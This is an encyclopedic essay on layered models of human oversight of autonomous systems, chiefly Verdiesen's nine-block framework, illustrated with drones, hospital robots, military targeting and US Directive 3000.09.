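# Layered models of human oversight: technical, socio-technical and governance control of autonomous systems

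## What problem are layered models of oversight meant to solve?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing every step. Human oversight is how people keep such a machine within limits and answer for what it does. Layered models divide oversight into three layers. The technical layer is the machine itself, the socio-technical layer is the people who set it up, supervise it and account for it, and the governance layer is the institutions that authorise and review its use. Oversight at each layer takes place before, during and after use. The best-developed layered model is the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum designed for autonomous weapons.

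Verdiesen's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes an armed drone that flies over soldiers clearing a road of improvised bombs and finds its own way around the area of operation. It is programmed to stay out of a restricted zone and away from electronic-warfare equipment that could jam it. To go beyond the thesis's example, suppose the jamming equipment moves and the drone avoids it by taking a new route through the restricted zone. No human chose that route. The drone has executive autonomy, which means that it chooses how to reach a goal people have set.

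It is unclear who should have prevented this, because several people could have. The programmers could have ranked the two prohibitions, the operator could have asked what the drone would do if they clashed, the commander could have picked another drone, and whoever authorised the mission could have ruled out autonomous flight anywhere near the zone. Who must explain it afterwards is a separate question, since the officer who has to write the report may know nothing about route planning, and an engineer who understands it may have nobody to report to.

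### Control without a hand on the controls

The missing element here is usually called meaningful human control, the requirement that humans keep enough control over an autonomous system to remain morally responsible for what it does. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding what is going on, has no substantive control.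 They add that the word "meaningful" mainly marks a concept that still needs a definition.

The second premise means that requiring an operator to approve every change of route, the obvious remedy for the drone, would not work, because an operator with two seconds to decide and a green button to press would also approve the incursion.

In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make control over it effective. All three would apply to a rifle as well as a drone, so they do not identify what is distinctive about autonomy. They also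 reflect the narrow reading of meaningful human control, as a relation between one operator or commander and one device. This reading is a little less narrow than its critics suggest, since the third component includes designers and trainers, but only as people who prepare things for the operator.

Even on this reading, people disagree about how close the human has to be. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that somebody must take a "near-time" decision to start each attack. Mark Roorda holds that commanders keep control if they properly follow NATO's targeting procedures beforehand, even if no human is involved at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time. But they doubt his assumption that present procedures are enough,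 because a commander can follow every step and still not understand what the weapon can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control draws on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe who sees someone in danger in the street but cannot go out to help fails the first test, because the phobia prevents action on a reason that the agoraphobe fully accepts. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two tests into necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

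The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", so matching them by luck is not enough. The test is whether the system would have adjusted its behaviour appropriately if the reasons or the facts had been different, a counterfactual idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One illustration is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drone that has stayed out of the restricted zone on a hundred flights may have the same defect, because its best route may never have crossed the zone until the jammer moved.

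The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects. A familiar example is a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

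The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the drone's programmers know that the route planner can trade one prohibition off against the other, but regard the use of the drone as the army's business. The commander accepts responsibility for the flight, but believes that the planner will never cross the edge of the zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of gap, in which the condition fails even though nobody has acted in bad faith. For them, tracing therefore involves much more than finding someone to blame, because it requires people who are able and willing to act before anything goes wrong.

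Neither condition makes a system good. A commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war commits a crime with a system that is under meaningful human control, a consequence the two philosophers accept.

This broad reading requires the reasons to be human, but not necessarily the operator's. They may also be those of designers, legislators and policy-makers, and it is hard to decide whose reasons should count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the idea has also spread beyond weapons to many other contexts where people want to avoid a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

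Verdiesen thinks that meaningful human control will not suffice, for three reasons. First, different disciplines mean different things by "control". Second, engineers and soldiers usually mean the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which people lose once they have launched an autonomous weapon. Third, the literature on such weapons offers no consistent, usable concept of control. The second reason applies only if control requires direct intervention, a requirement that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly drop. It also assumes a strict definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that nobody can call back. A better objection to their broader account of control is that it lacks institutional detail. They call for new training, licensing and liability rules, but they do not say which body checks whether the tracking and tracing conditions are met, or what that body can do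 when they are not. Verdiesen's proposal of "oversight" is meant to fill this gap.

### Answering for what happened

A body of that kind needs to be able to demand an account from people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, Bovens (2007) complained that the word accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

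Each part of the definition excludes something. If the army published the drone's flight log, that would be transparency, which helps accountability but falls short of it because no particular body has to examine the log. If the commander gave a frank interview out of goodwill, that would also fall short, because the commander had no obligation to give it. The consequences need not be punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. But Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being called to account from merely providing information.

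The forum can be political, legal, administrative, professional or social. For the drone, these might be parliament, a military court, an audit office, a professional association of engineers, and campaign groups concerned with such weapons. Bovens is unsure about social forums, since campaigners often cannot judge or sanction anyone. Each forum applies its own standards, so a single actor may have to satisfy several bodies with different demands.

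The forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, let the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member to account, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest, but it requires the forum to separate the contributions, which is difficult when there are so many. Separating them is even harder with the drone, because one contributor is a route planner that no forum can summon.

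Accountability in this sense differs from blame. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates five kinds of responsibility. Responsibility as a virtue and the obligation to see to it that something is the case are forward-looking, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking. On his account, A has forward-looking responsibility for X when A owes it to B to see to it that X, and backward-looking responsibility when it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X. The latter is fitting when A is capable of acting responsibly, is causally connected to the outcome through an act or omission, and is reasonably suspected of having done something wrong. The burden of proof then shifts to A, who has to show by giving an account that the blame belongs elsewhere.

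The drone's operator may have a forward-looking duty to headquarters to keep the drone out of the zone. After the incursion, the operator has to explain what happened, and may have a good explanation, such as that the jammer moved and the manual described the boundary as absolute. In that case the operator is accountable but not to blame. Although the duty usually comes first, Van de Poel also allows that people can be accountable for something they had no prior duty to prevent.

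For Bovens, control means having power over somebody, and it includes orders, laws and financial incentives. Accountability is only one form of control. The order that created the restricted zone controlled the drone's crew but didn't oblige anyone to explain anything, so it was not a form of accountability. An inquiry after the flight does oblige people to explain, and it also controls them, because officers who expect an inquiry plan the next flight differently. Roff and Moyes likewise argue that accountability for the use of weapons comes after the event but sets expectations that guide people beforehand.

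Oversight is harder to define. Verdiesen calls it broader than meaningful human control because it includes the governance mechanisms of institutions, but this describes its scope more than what it is. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about responsibility in general, is more definite. He says that seeing to it that something happens means satisfying yourself that some process will bring it about, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing it when it does not. On that model, a person controls the drone by changing where it flies, and oversees it by checking and correcting the arrangements through which others control it. The two overlap, because an overseer who can ground the drone is also controlling it.

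### Where the layers and phases came from

The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework crosses three layers with three phases to get nine blocks, and both axes are borrowed goods.

The layers come from cybersecurity. Van den Berg (2015), in *Wat maakt cyber security anders dan informatiebeveiliging?* ("What makes cyber security different from information security?"), argued that his field should protect what people do with information technology, from making payments to running a water supply remotely, rather than the availability, exclusivity and integrity of information. He considered the technology fairly meaningless without a context of use. He drew cyberspace as three rings. The inner, technical ring makes these activities possible. The middle, socio-technical ring consists of the activities themselves, where people and technology interact. In the outer, governance ring, institutions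 steer the other two. Availability, exclusivity and integrity remained the security goals only in the inner ring, and the level of acceptable risk became a political decision. His evidence was slight. He reported that professionals on a master's course designed around the model had embraced it, and that it cleared up many discussions.

Van den Berg's rings apply fairly easily to weapons. A drone's route planner belongs in the inner ring, the crew's work in the middle one, and the authority that approved the mission in the outer one. The fit is imperfect because the inner ring enables what people do, whereas an autonomous drone also makes its own choices. *A Basic Set of Mental Models*, an English-language account of the same rings, allows that intelligent services might count as part of the socio-technical layer, so the line between the machine and the people around it was never quite firm.

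One of the two sources for the phases is Roff and Moyes, who divided control over weapons into ante bellum (design, purchase and training before hostilities), in bello (control over attacks) and post bellum (accountability). They call these periods "layers", which can be confusing. The main worry is a loss of control during use, but they argue that nobody can fully address it without also looking at the design beforehand and the accountability afterward.

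The other source is Madalina Busuioc's work on European Union agencies, which the EU's institutions set up to work at arm's length. Her conference paper *Autonomy, Accountability and Control* (2007) presented a scheme of three kinds of control for when a principal delegates a task to an agent, and a later article, *Accountability, Control and Independence*, sets it out in full. Ex ante, or proactive, control is the basic mandate, which defines the agent's powers and tasks and so the boundaries within which it may act independently. Ongoing, or simultaneous, control is an informal type of direct control in which the principal steers or determines the agent's future actions, reducing the discretion that the mandate granted. Ex post control is accountability as Bovens defines it, a process of information, discussion and evaluation after the fact to establish how far the agent has lived up to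 the mandate and stayed within its zone of discretion.

Busuioc uses "discretion" to mean that the principal has specified the goals but not the specific actions. The nine-block framework mistakenly uses that phrase to describe ongoing control itself. As a result, an agent left alone with a goal counts as being under ongoing control by the framework's wording, but not in Busuioc's scheme.

Busuioc also worried that the European Commission was quietly reversing the original delegation to agencies. Agency board members told her that the Commission usually had a single vote but got its way by hinting that it might withhold money. A lack of ongoing control can therefore be healthy for an agency, provided that accountability is strong, but few people would say that of an armed drone. An agency also has a director who can explain its decisions to parliament, whereas the drone's route across the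 restricted zone has to be explained by somebody who did not choose it.

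## How does the nine-block framework work?

The framework is a grid with time on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis runs up from the inside of the machine to the institutions furthest from it, and the socio-technical layer lies where inside and outside meet. Each block contains one condition for keeping the system under human control. Verdiesen numbers the blocks from the top left.

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
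|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Block 1, supervision: institutions set up forums and define who must account to whom. | Block 2, oversight: an institution monitors the system's use as it happens. Verdiesen's literature review found no such process, so this block is blank in her diagram. | Block 3, review: forums can demand an account and impose sanctions if it is unsatisfactory. |
| Socio-technical | Block 4, control in advance: operators can set the right limits and correctly judge what the system can and cannot do. | Block 5, ongoing control: operators understand what the system is doing and can interact with it well enough to supervise it. | Block 6, accountability: operators can inspect and assess what the system did, and so account for it. |
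| Technical | Block 7, input: the system can receive the right input from its operator, such as the boundaries of the area where it may operate. | Block 8, feedback: a robust and verifiable mechanism checks the output against the goals. | Block 9, output: people can verify and understand the output and the processes behind it. |

The three rows contain very different kinds of conditions. The bottom row covers properties of a machine, which an engineer can test. The conditions in the middle row are psychological and motivational, so checking block 4 would be closer to giving the drone's operator an exam, for example to find out whether they know that the route planner may trade one prohibition off against another. The top row's conditions are political and institutional, and checking them means reading mandates and finding out what powers a forum actually has.

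The middle row also covers less than van den Berg's ring of human activities, because blocks 4, 5 and 6 describe only operators. The framework has no block for the programmers who could have ranked the drone's two prohibitions, although their work determines the input that block 7 can accept.

The phases need some interpretation outside the military. A weapon has a launch and an impact, but a hospital's software may run for years without a clear "after". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest a workable reading in which design decisions come before use, operational decisions during it, and review after it. A review of what a system did last month then counts as "after", even if the system is still running.

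### What control means in each layer

Each row is based on a different idea of control. In engineering, control means comparing a system's output with its goal and acting to reduce the difference. A household thermostat does this, as does the far more complex control system of a nuclear power plant. Verdiesen lists four features of such systems. Their responses unfold over time and depend on earlier responses, they have to be stable, they use sensors to determine how accurate the control is, and they compensate for the limits of their own components.

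Verdiesen finds this idea too mechanical to describe a person who must remain accountable for an intelligent machine. A thermostat can hold a room at 16 degrees all winter, but its control loop doesn't determine whether 16 was the right temperature or who is accountable if an elderly tenant falls ill.

In the socio-technical view, control is power over another agent's behaviour. Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, gives the usual definition, that X controls Y if X can induce Y's behaviour. The instruments of control include regulations, sanctions and political instructions. This view brings control closer to accountability because it concerns people working on shared tasks. Verdiesen objects that it does not explicitly cover power over intelligent machines. The objection is a little odd, because she also says that either agent may be a technological system, but it makes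 most sense as a point about the instruments. Sanctions, for example, work on people who want to avoid them, so they would not work on a machine such as a route planner.

In the governance layer, control means that institutions or forums supervise what agents do. Here Verdiesen relies on Udo Pesch's work on engineers. Engineers deal with the market, the state and science at once, so they have no clearly defined forum to answer to. Their codes of conduct have too little institutional backing to make up for this. As a substitute, some engineers use methods such as value-sensitive design, which brings moral values into the design process. Pesch argues that because no institution makes engineers routinely consider values, people can judge and correct a design's moral effects only once it is in use.

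The engineering and socio-technical ideas have incomplete definitions, whereas the governance idea falls short because, according to Pesch, the institutions it requires barely exist, at least for engineers. Combining the three ideas can fix the definitions, but somebody still has to create those institutions.

Existing forums also vary in strength. Erika de Wet, writing about international institutions, distinguishes three forms of oversight. In the vertical form, a parent body can control and sanction the body below it. The horizontal form is often voluntary and relies mostly on social pressure or public shaming. In the intermediate form, the overseeing body has a formal mandate but no place in the hierarchy, and it often reports to someone higher up. Block 3 requires the power to sanction, so an advisory board that can only publish criticism would not meet the requirement.

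### Three accountability gaps

Verdiesen also identifies one accountability gap for each layer. She notes that many writers use the term differently. Rebecca Crootof, for example, worries that autonomous weapons may commit serious violations of the laws of war for which nobody is criminally liable. That is a gap in liability, whereas Verdiesen's three gaps concern whether anybody can explain what happened and whether anybody is required to do so.

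A medical case can illustrate all three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes a tool that analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the result and makes the decision. Suppose the tool estimates a low probability for a patient who has a haemorrhage, the radiologist agrees, and the patient's family later asks why.

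A technical gap exists if nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decision. For example, the hospital's tool may not record the score it displayed or the software version that produced it. Even a skilled and willing radiologist then cannot give a meaningful account.

A socio-technical gap arises when the information exists and an expert could interpret it, but the people using the system lack the skill or knowledge to do so. The radiologist may have the full record but not know that the tool performs badly when a patient moves during the scan. Verdiesen adds that people may lack the motivation to work out what a system did. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests another cause, which her definition does not cover. Clinician review is insufficient when clinicians have too little time to question the output or receive too many automatic recommendations. Even a skilled and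 motivated expert cannot say much about why the tool went wrong with only ninety seconds per scan.

In a governance gap, no institution makes people explain themselves. The radiologist could give a good account, but the hospital has no audit or incident board to ask for one, and nobody questions the engineers or managers either. Verdiesen points out that such a gap also leaves junior people unprotected. If no forum examines the decision to buy the tool, the radiologist who signed the report may take the blame for it.

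The gaps affect each other. Better records are of little use to staff who cannot read them. A governance gap can also produce a socio-technical one, because staff who never expect questions have less reason to learn how the machine works.

A governance gap can exist without an autonomous machine. In 2010 Philip Alston, then a UN special rapporteur, described an "accountability vacuum" around targeted killings, which he defined as deliberate killings of specific individuals by states or armed groups. States had failed to disclose their safeguards, or how they would investigate and punish wrongful killings. People had chosen those targets, and a more transparent weapon would not have led the states to disclose more.

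### How a fault travels through the blocks

The blocks depend on one another for information. The input in block 7 supplies the feedback loop in block 8 and shapes the output in block 9. Operators need that output, and some understanding of it, to give the account in block 6 that the forum in block 3 needs. According to Verdiesen, the presence or absence of adequate supervision beforehand, in block 1, influences every other block down to the machine's output.

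This could happen with a hospital delivery robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes hospitals that use systems whose operating boundaries they cannot independently verify. It also describes people confusing capability with permission. When a manufacturer demonstrates that a robot can navigate a corridor or deliver a meal tray, people conclude that it should do so in their hospital. In the nine-block framework, this is a defect in block 1, because no institution has decided where the robot may go or who is accountable for it.

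Now suppose such a robot arrives on a hospital floor with an isolation ward. Nobody has given the staff any restrictions to apply (block 4), so they enter the whole floor as the permitted area (block 7). The feedback loop checks whether the robot is progressing towards its destination (block 8). The robot takes the shortest route, through the isolation ward, and the log records a successful delivery (block 9).

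Verdiesen writes that without appropriate input there is no feedback loop and no output. The robot's case is worse, because the loop runs and produces an output, and both look fine even though the loop has compared the robot's progress with the wrong goal. Someone who checked only the technical layer would find no fault. To see it, they would have to know what the hospital should have decided in block 1.

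The other dependency Verdiesen traces starts from the blank in block 2. If no institution oversees the system during use, none supervises the people who are supposed to control it, which may weaken block 5. For example, one technician might be watching forty robots overnight, with nobody outside the shift to notice that this is too many for one person.

The weakness then affects block 6. After a robot knocks over a patient, the technician reports having watched the camera feed and pressed the stop button at once. No independent body was monitoring, so nobody can confirm this account, and the review in block 3 has to rely on it. Verdiesen writes only that the missing block "may" or "could" cause the later deficiencies.

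The caution is justified, especially for the step from block 2 to block 6. Aircraft accident investigators routinely use flight recorders to reconstruct flights that no institution was watching closely. Investigators could likewise learn when someone pressed the stop button from a complete log that the technician could not alter. A missing block 2 therefore damages accountability mainly where block 9 is also weak, or where the people under review keep the records. The effect on block 5 is harder to repair, because reading a log afterwards does not help a patient whom the robot has already knocked over.

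Verdiesen also wants a connection from block 3 back to block 1, so that the findings of a review shape the mandate for the next use. Without it, an inquiry could establish why the robot entered the isolation ward, and the hospital could still approve the next robot in the same way.

### Does combining the layers secure control?

The main claim of the framework's designers is that combining control mechanisms in all three layers will lead to comprehensive human oversight, which in turn may secure control and accountability. Set out as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

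1. Holding people to account for an autonomous system requires strong mechanisms to oversee, discuss and verify what the system does.
2. The system's behaviour results from the interaction of technical, human and institutional components.
3. The engineering, socio-technical and governance ideas of control each fall short of what accountability requires.
4. Meaningful human control, even on the broad reading, does not include the design of institutions in the governance layer.
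5. So people should combine control mechanisms in all three layers, and the combination is comprehensive human oversight.
6. Comprehensive human oversight "may ensure solid controllability and accountability" for the system's behaviour.

The first four steps give decent support to the fifth, which is partly a matter of definition, since "comprehensive human oversight" is the designers' name for the combination. The sixth step, which is the substantive claim, does not follow, because three layers that are each insufficient alone may also be insufficient together. The wording partly allows for this, since "may" weakens the guarantee implied by "ensure". Almost any sensible safeguard could satisfy a weak reading of the claim, and the argument does not support a strong one.

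There is little evidence of how well the framework works. Verdiesen collected comments on the framework from academic, military and industry experts at presentations and in group discussions, and revised it in response. She says that it still needs a structured validation study and that she has applied it to only one case, an aerial autonomous weapon.

The meaning of "combining" is also unclear. It could mean that all nine blocks have to work. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all nine worked would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Or the blocks could be backups, so that any one of them could catch a fault the others had missed. The chance that all nine failed would then be 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The 90% figure is invented to illustrate how much depends on the way the blocks connect.

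Most of the dependencies that Verdiesen describes look like a chain. The blocks are not independent, because a single bad decision in block 1 can undermine several of them at once. Some blocks do work as backups. For example, a good log can make up for the lack of live monitoring. However, blocks 3, 6 and 9 apply only after use, so they can make the next accident less likely but cannot prevent the one under review.

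Manheim and Homewood divide the grid in a similar way. They reserve the word "control" for technical and socio-technical measures before and during use (blocks 4, 5, 7 and 8), which can prevent a failure. They call the other five blocks oversight, which mostly detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to take more care next time. Oversight can prevent a failure only by leading to some form of control. For example, testers who attack a system before its release may discover a serious weakness, but someone still has to act on the discovery to prevent harm.

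Under this division, an organisation could fill all five oversight blocks and still have no means of stopping its system. Verdiesen's terms make this harder to notice. She follows Bovens in treating accountability as a form of control and labels block 6 accordingly, so an organisation that holds a thorough inquiry after every accident can say it has control in place.

Even a full set of control blocks may not prevent failures. Medical infusion pumps have programmed limits on dose and flow rate (block 7), and staff monitor them continuously (block 5). Manheim and Homewood point out that failures still happen, through miscommunication or because staff who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible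 for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The technician with forty robots is in roughly that position.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the architecture of oversight (its components) from the process by which information and interventions pass between them. The nine-block framework mostly describes architecture. The operators' account in block 6 feeds the review in block 3, but the framework does not specify what the account must contain or how soon the forum must receive it.

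A grid like this is better at revealing gaps in control than at certifying control. An empty block 5 means that nobody is supervising the system while it runs, but a filled one doesn't establish that the person assigned can do the job. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites a related warning from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting. Operators have to trust their superiors and their systems for an operation to work, but trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control over it.

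Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful supervision is not always possible, so developers and deployers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient for the risk. Manheim and Homewood want each safeguard to have a written record of the risks it addresses, how humans are involved, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail, and when someone will review it. The review matters because a safeguard can stop working without anyone altering it. For example, a self-driving car may be safe enough in heavy rain as long as an adult inside can take over, but it loses that safeguard when it drives children to school on their own.

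## What gaps does the framework find in the control of autonomous weapons?

The framework's designers tried out their grid on the Dutch armed forces. For each block, they listed the instruments that control ordinary weapons, then asked which would still work on an autonomous weapon.

### How the Dutch control ordinary weapons

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Block 1, mission mandate: the UN or NATO sets the tasks of a mission, without details about weapons. | Block 2, targeting process: commanders and staff work out which targets to act against, and how. | Block 3, post-mission review: an evaluation informs parliament of the mission's results and progress. |
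| Socio-technical | Block 4, rules of engagement and related measures: these settle when troops may use force, where, and under whose command. | Block 5, forward air control: a controller supervises the release of a weapon, more or less closely. | Block 6, After Action Report: troops report every use of a weapon, and the military police pass the report to the public prosecutor. |
| Technical | Block 7, weapon control status: a setting determines how freely a crew may fire. | Block 8, feedback: some weapons, such as guided missiles, correct their course, but most have no feedback loop after launch. | Block 9, Battle Damage Assessment: the military checks whether an attack had its intended effect and what else it damaged. |

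In air defence, for example, a weapon control status of "weapons hold" allows a crew to fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" allows it to fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine which of these settings are available, so decisions before use run down the first column. After use, information runs up the last column. The damage assessment goes into the After Action Report, which should then go into the post-mission review.

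The review provides weaker oversight than its place in the top row suggests. It is public and mentions the rules of engagement and how many times troops used weapons. A member of parliament could use it to ask why there were forty strikes, but not how a weapon came to hit one vehicle rather than another. A second review follows five years later only if the government asks for one. The After Action Report, though in the middle row, looks like the stronger check because it goes to a prosecutor outside the chain of command who can start a criminal case.

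The designers also found that the loop from block 3 back to block 1 often stays open. The UN or NATO drafts the mandate, but each country conducts its own review, and it is hard to get one country's lessons into a document that many countries must agree on. Lower down, the loop closes more often because the military controls both ends. For example, officers can change the rules of engagement after reading the After Action Reports. A government can attach its own conditions to the troops it contributes and could include the lessons there, so the multilateral text need not be the obstacle the designers consider it to be.

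### What changes when the weapon is autonomous

The framework's concept of autonomy comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who define it as a three-term relation in which a subject x is autonomous about a goal μ with respect to a second subject y. For example, the drone from the road-clearing mission is autonomous about its route with respect to its operator, who sets only the destination. An agent with executive autonomy can choose its means but not its goals. An agent with goal autonomy can also set its own goals, and one with social autonomy can carry out its goals without other agents.

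According to the designers, even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, because people set its goal and decide to deploy it. But executive autonomy can include the decisions that most worry critics of these weapons. If the goal is to stop an armoured column, judging whether a vehicle belongs to the column and picking which vehicle to hit are both means to that goal, and so can be left to the weapon.

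The framework uses a 2015 definition of fully autonomous weapons from two Dutch government advisory bodies. Under this definition, the weapon selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, without human intervention. A human must first decide to deploy it, knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.

Under that definition, control in the first and last columns is largely unchanged. People still set the weapon's criteria under the rules of engagement and within the mandate. Afterwards they can still assess the damage, file a report and review the mission. The designers conclude that the existing instruments are sufficient to limit an operation's location, duration and weapons.

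The framework finds two gaps, both in the middle column. In block 8, the weapon runs its own feedback loop, as a heat-seeking missile does. But in block 5, no instrument controls the specific actions by which it reaches its goal, because executive autonomy means the weapon chooses those actions itself. In block 2, no independent institution monitors those actions.

The designers link the block 2 gap to the governance accountability gap and the block 5 gap to the socio-technical accountability gap, but either block's gap can occur without the accountability gap linked to it. The socio-technical accountability gap concerns understanding, and an operator may understand a weapon perfectly and still be unable to stop it, just as a gunner cannot stop a shell once it is fired. An army with no live monitor can still face a demanding inquiry afterwards. Losing control during an attack is different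 from losing accountability, though it makes accountability harder in some cases.

### Is block 2 really empty?

Block 2 is blank in the version of the grid based on academic literature. The targeting process fills it in the Dutch version, but it is blank again in the version for autonomous weapons because the grid's designers now ask for a mechanism that is independent of the military.

The framework's designers say the gap exists because nobody outside the armed forces monitors the targeting process, and soldiers who break the law answer to a military court only after the event. The gap therefore comes from the requirement of independence, and autonomy adds nothing to it, since no independent body watches a Dutch pilot drop an ordinary bomb either. The designers also apply the requirement unevenly, because NATO may both write the mandate in block 1 and run the mission.

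There is a better argument for a gap in block 2, and it doesn't depend on independence. "During use" can mean while the mission is under way or while a particular weapon is in the air. The targeting process has six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, they analyse which capabilities would suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and finally the military assesses the result. Most of this takes place during the mission but before anyone releases a weapon. (The designers list the targeting process in block 4 as well, which fits.)

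In an ordinary air strike on a bridge, the staff have examined that particular bridge before the pilot takes off, so it hardly matters that their review ends there. For an autonomous weapon, they may have approved only a type of target, an area and a period, and the weapon selects the specific object after their review is over. The same process therefore covers less of the attack than it used to, even by the military's own standards.

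Independence may still be worth having, since without it the army under review is also the only source of evidence. But that reason applies to every weapon, and it would be more convincing if the designers had said so.

### Is the block 5 gap built into the definition?

If an autonomous weapon is by definition one that nobody can stop, then nobody can have ongoing control over it. Verdiesen relies on the same premise in preferring oversight to meaningful human control. The gap in ongoing control that the framework identifies in Dutch practice follows from this definition rather than from evidence about that practice.

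Other definitions do not have this result. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, counts "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous weapons. These can select and engage targets on their own while a person watches and can halt them. Similarly, a draft that the chair of the UN talks circulated in March 2026 describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The operator of such a weapon might still be able to intervene but choose not to.

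The framework is also inconsistent about what ongoing control means. The designers credit Busuioc with a definition under which a person specifies the goals but not the actions. A weapon with human-set goals meets that definition, so block 5 would be full. There is a gap only if ongoing control means steering the actions themselves. The condition stated in the block differs from both, since it requires only that operators understand the system well enough to supervise it.

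The designers also have a fallback argument that does not depend on the strict definition. They say it is an open question how far operators could supervise even a partly autonomous weapon, given its speed and complexity. For example, an operator may have an abort button but only two seconds to realise that it is needed. This version of the gap is more interesting because it could be true of some weapons and false of others. Testing it would require measuring how long operators need to notice a wrong target and comparing that with the time available. The designers offer no such measurements, but they add that the answer depends partly on what happens before and after use, including training and whether operators expect to have to explain their actions.

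### What does autonomy add to fire-and-forget?

The designers say that most existing weapons are fire-and-forget and have no feedback loop once launched. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, for example. The Forward Air Controller who fills block 5 for ordinary weapons controls their release, but cannot control many of them afterwards. A controller could also refuse to release an autonomous weapon, so it is fair to ask why the framework counts block 5 as full for the shell and empty for the autonomous weapon.

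Unlike the shell, the autonomous weapon has a working feedback loop in block 8, so in one respect it is under more control. It could be programmed to break off its attack if a bus pulled up beside the target. Autonomy moves some control from the operator to the machine, and whether that is a loss depends on what the machine checks for.

The best reply is that more remains undecided when an autonomous weapon is released. A gunner who fires a shell has chosen where it will land and, to within a minute or so, when, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly physical error. Someone who launches a weapon to search an area for several hours has set only a description of the target and some limits. Which object it hits, where and when it does so, and who is nearby will depend on events that have not happened yet. The commander still has to judge whether the attack is lawful, but must base that judgment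 on a forecast.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that civilian vehicles that a weapon could mistake for military ones arrive in the target area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the arrival rate, here 0.5 an hour. This is about 0.4% for a shell with a flight time of 30 seconds and about 86% for a weapon that searches for four hours. These figures are invented, and a vehicle's arrival would not necessarily lead to a mistaken attack. A larger search area would also raise the arrival rate.

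According to this reply, the gap is a matter of degree, and autonomy is only one of the things that widen it. A heat-seeking missile fired at an aircraft in plain view steers itself, but there is very little doubt about what it will hit. A landmine makes no meaningful choices, yet it may explode years after it was laid, under someone the soldier who laid it never imagined. The time between the last human judgement and the explosion, and the area and range of targets the weapon could hit, seem to matter more than whether it counts as autonomous. The framework could record these factors in blocks 4 and 7, where people set the limits, but it does not indicate how wide the limits may be before control is lost.

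The designers have not decided how to close either gap. Their first options are a monitoring process in block 2, a mechanism in block 5 and another mechanism inside the machine in block 8.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States probably has the most detailed public rules for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase is looser than "human control". According to a US government paper of 2018, the appropriate level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to steer it. A weapon with nothing in block 5 could in principle comply if people had exercised enough judgement beforehand.

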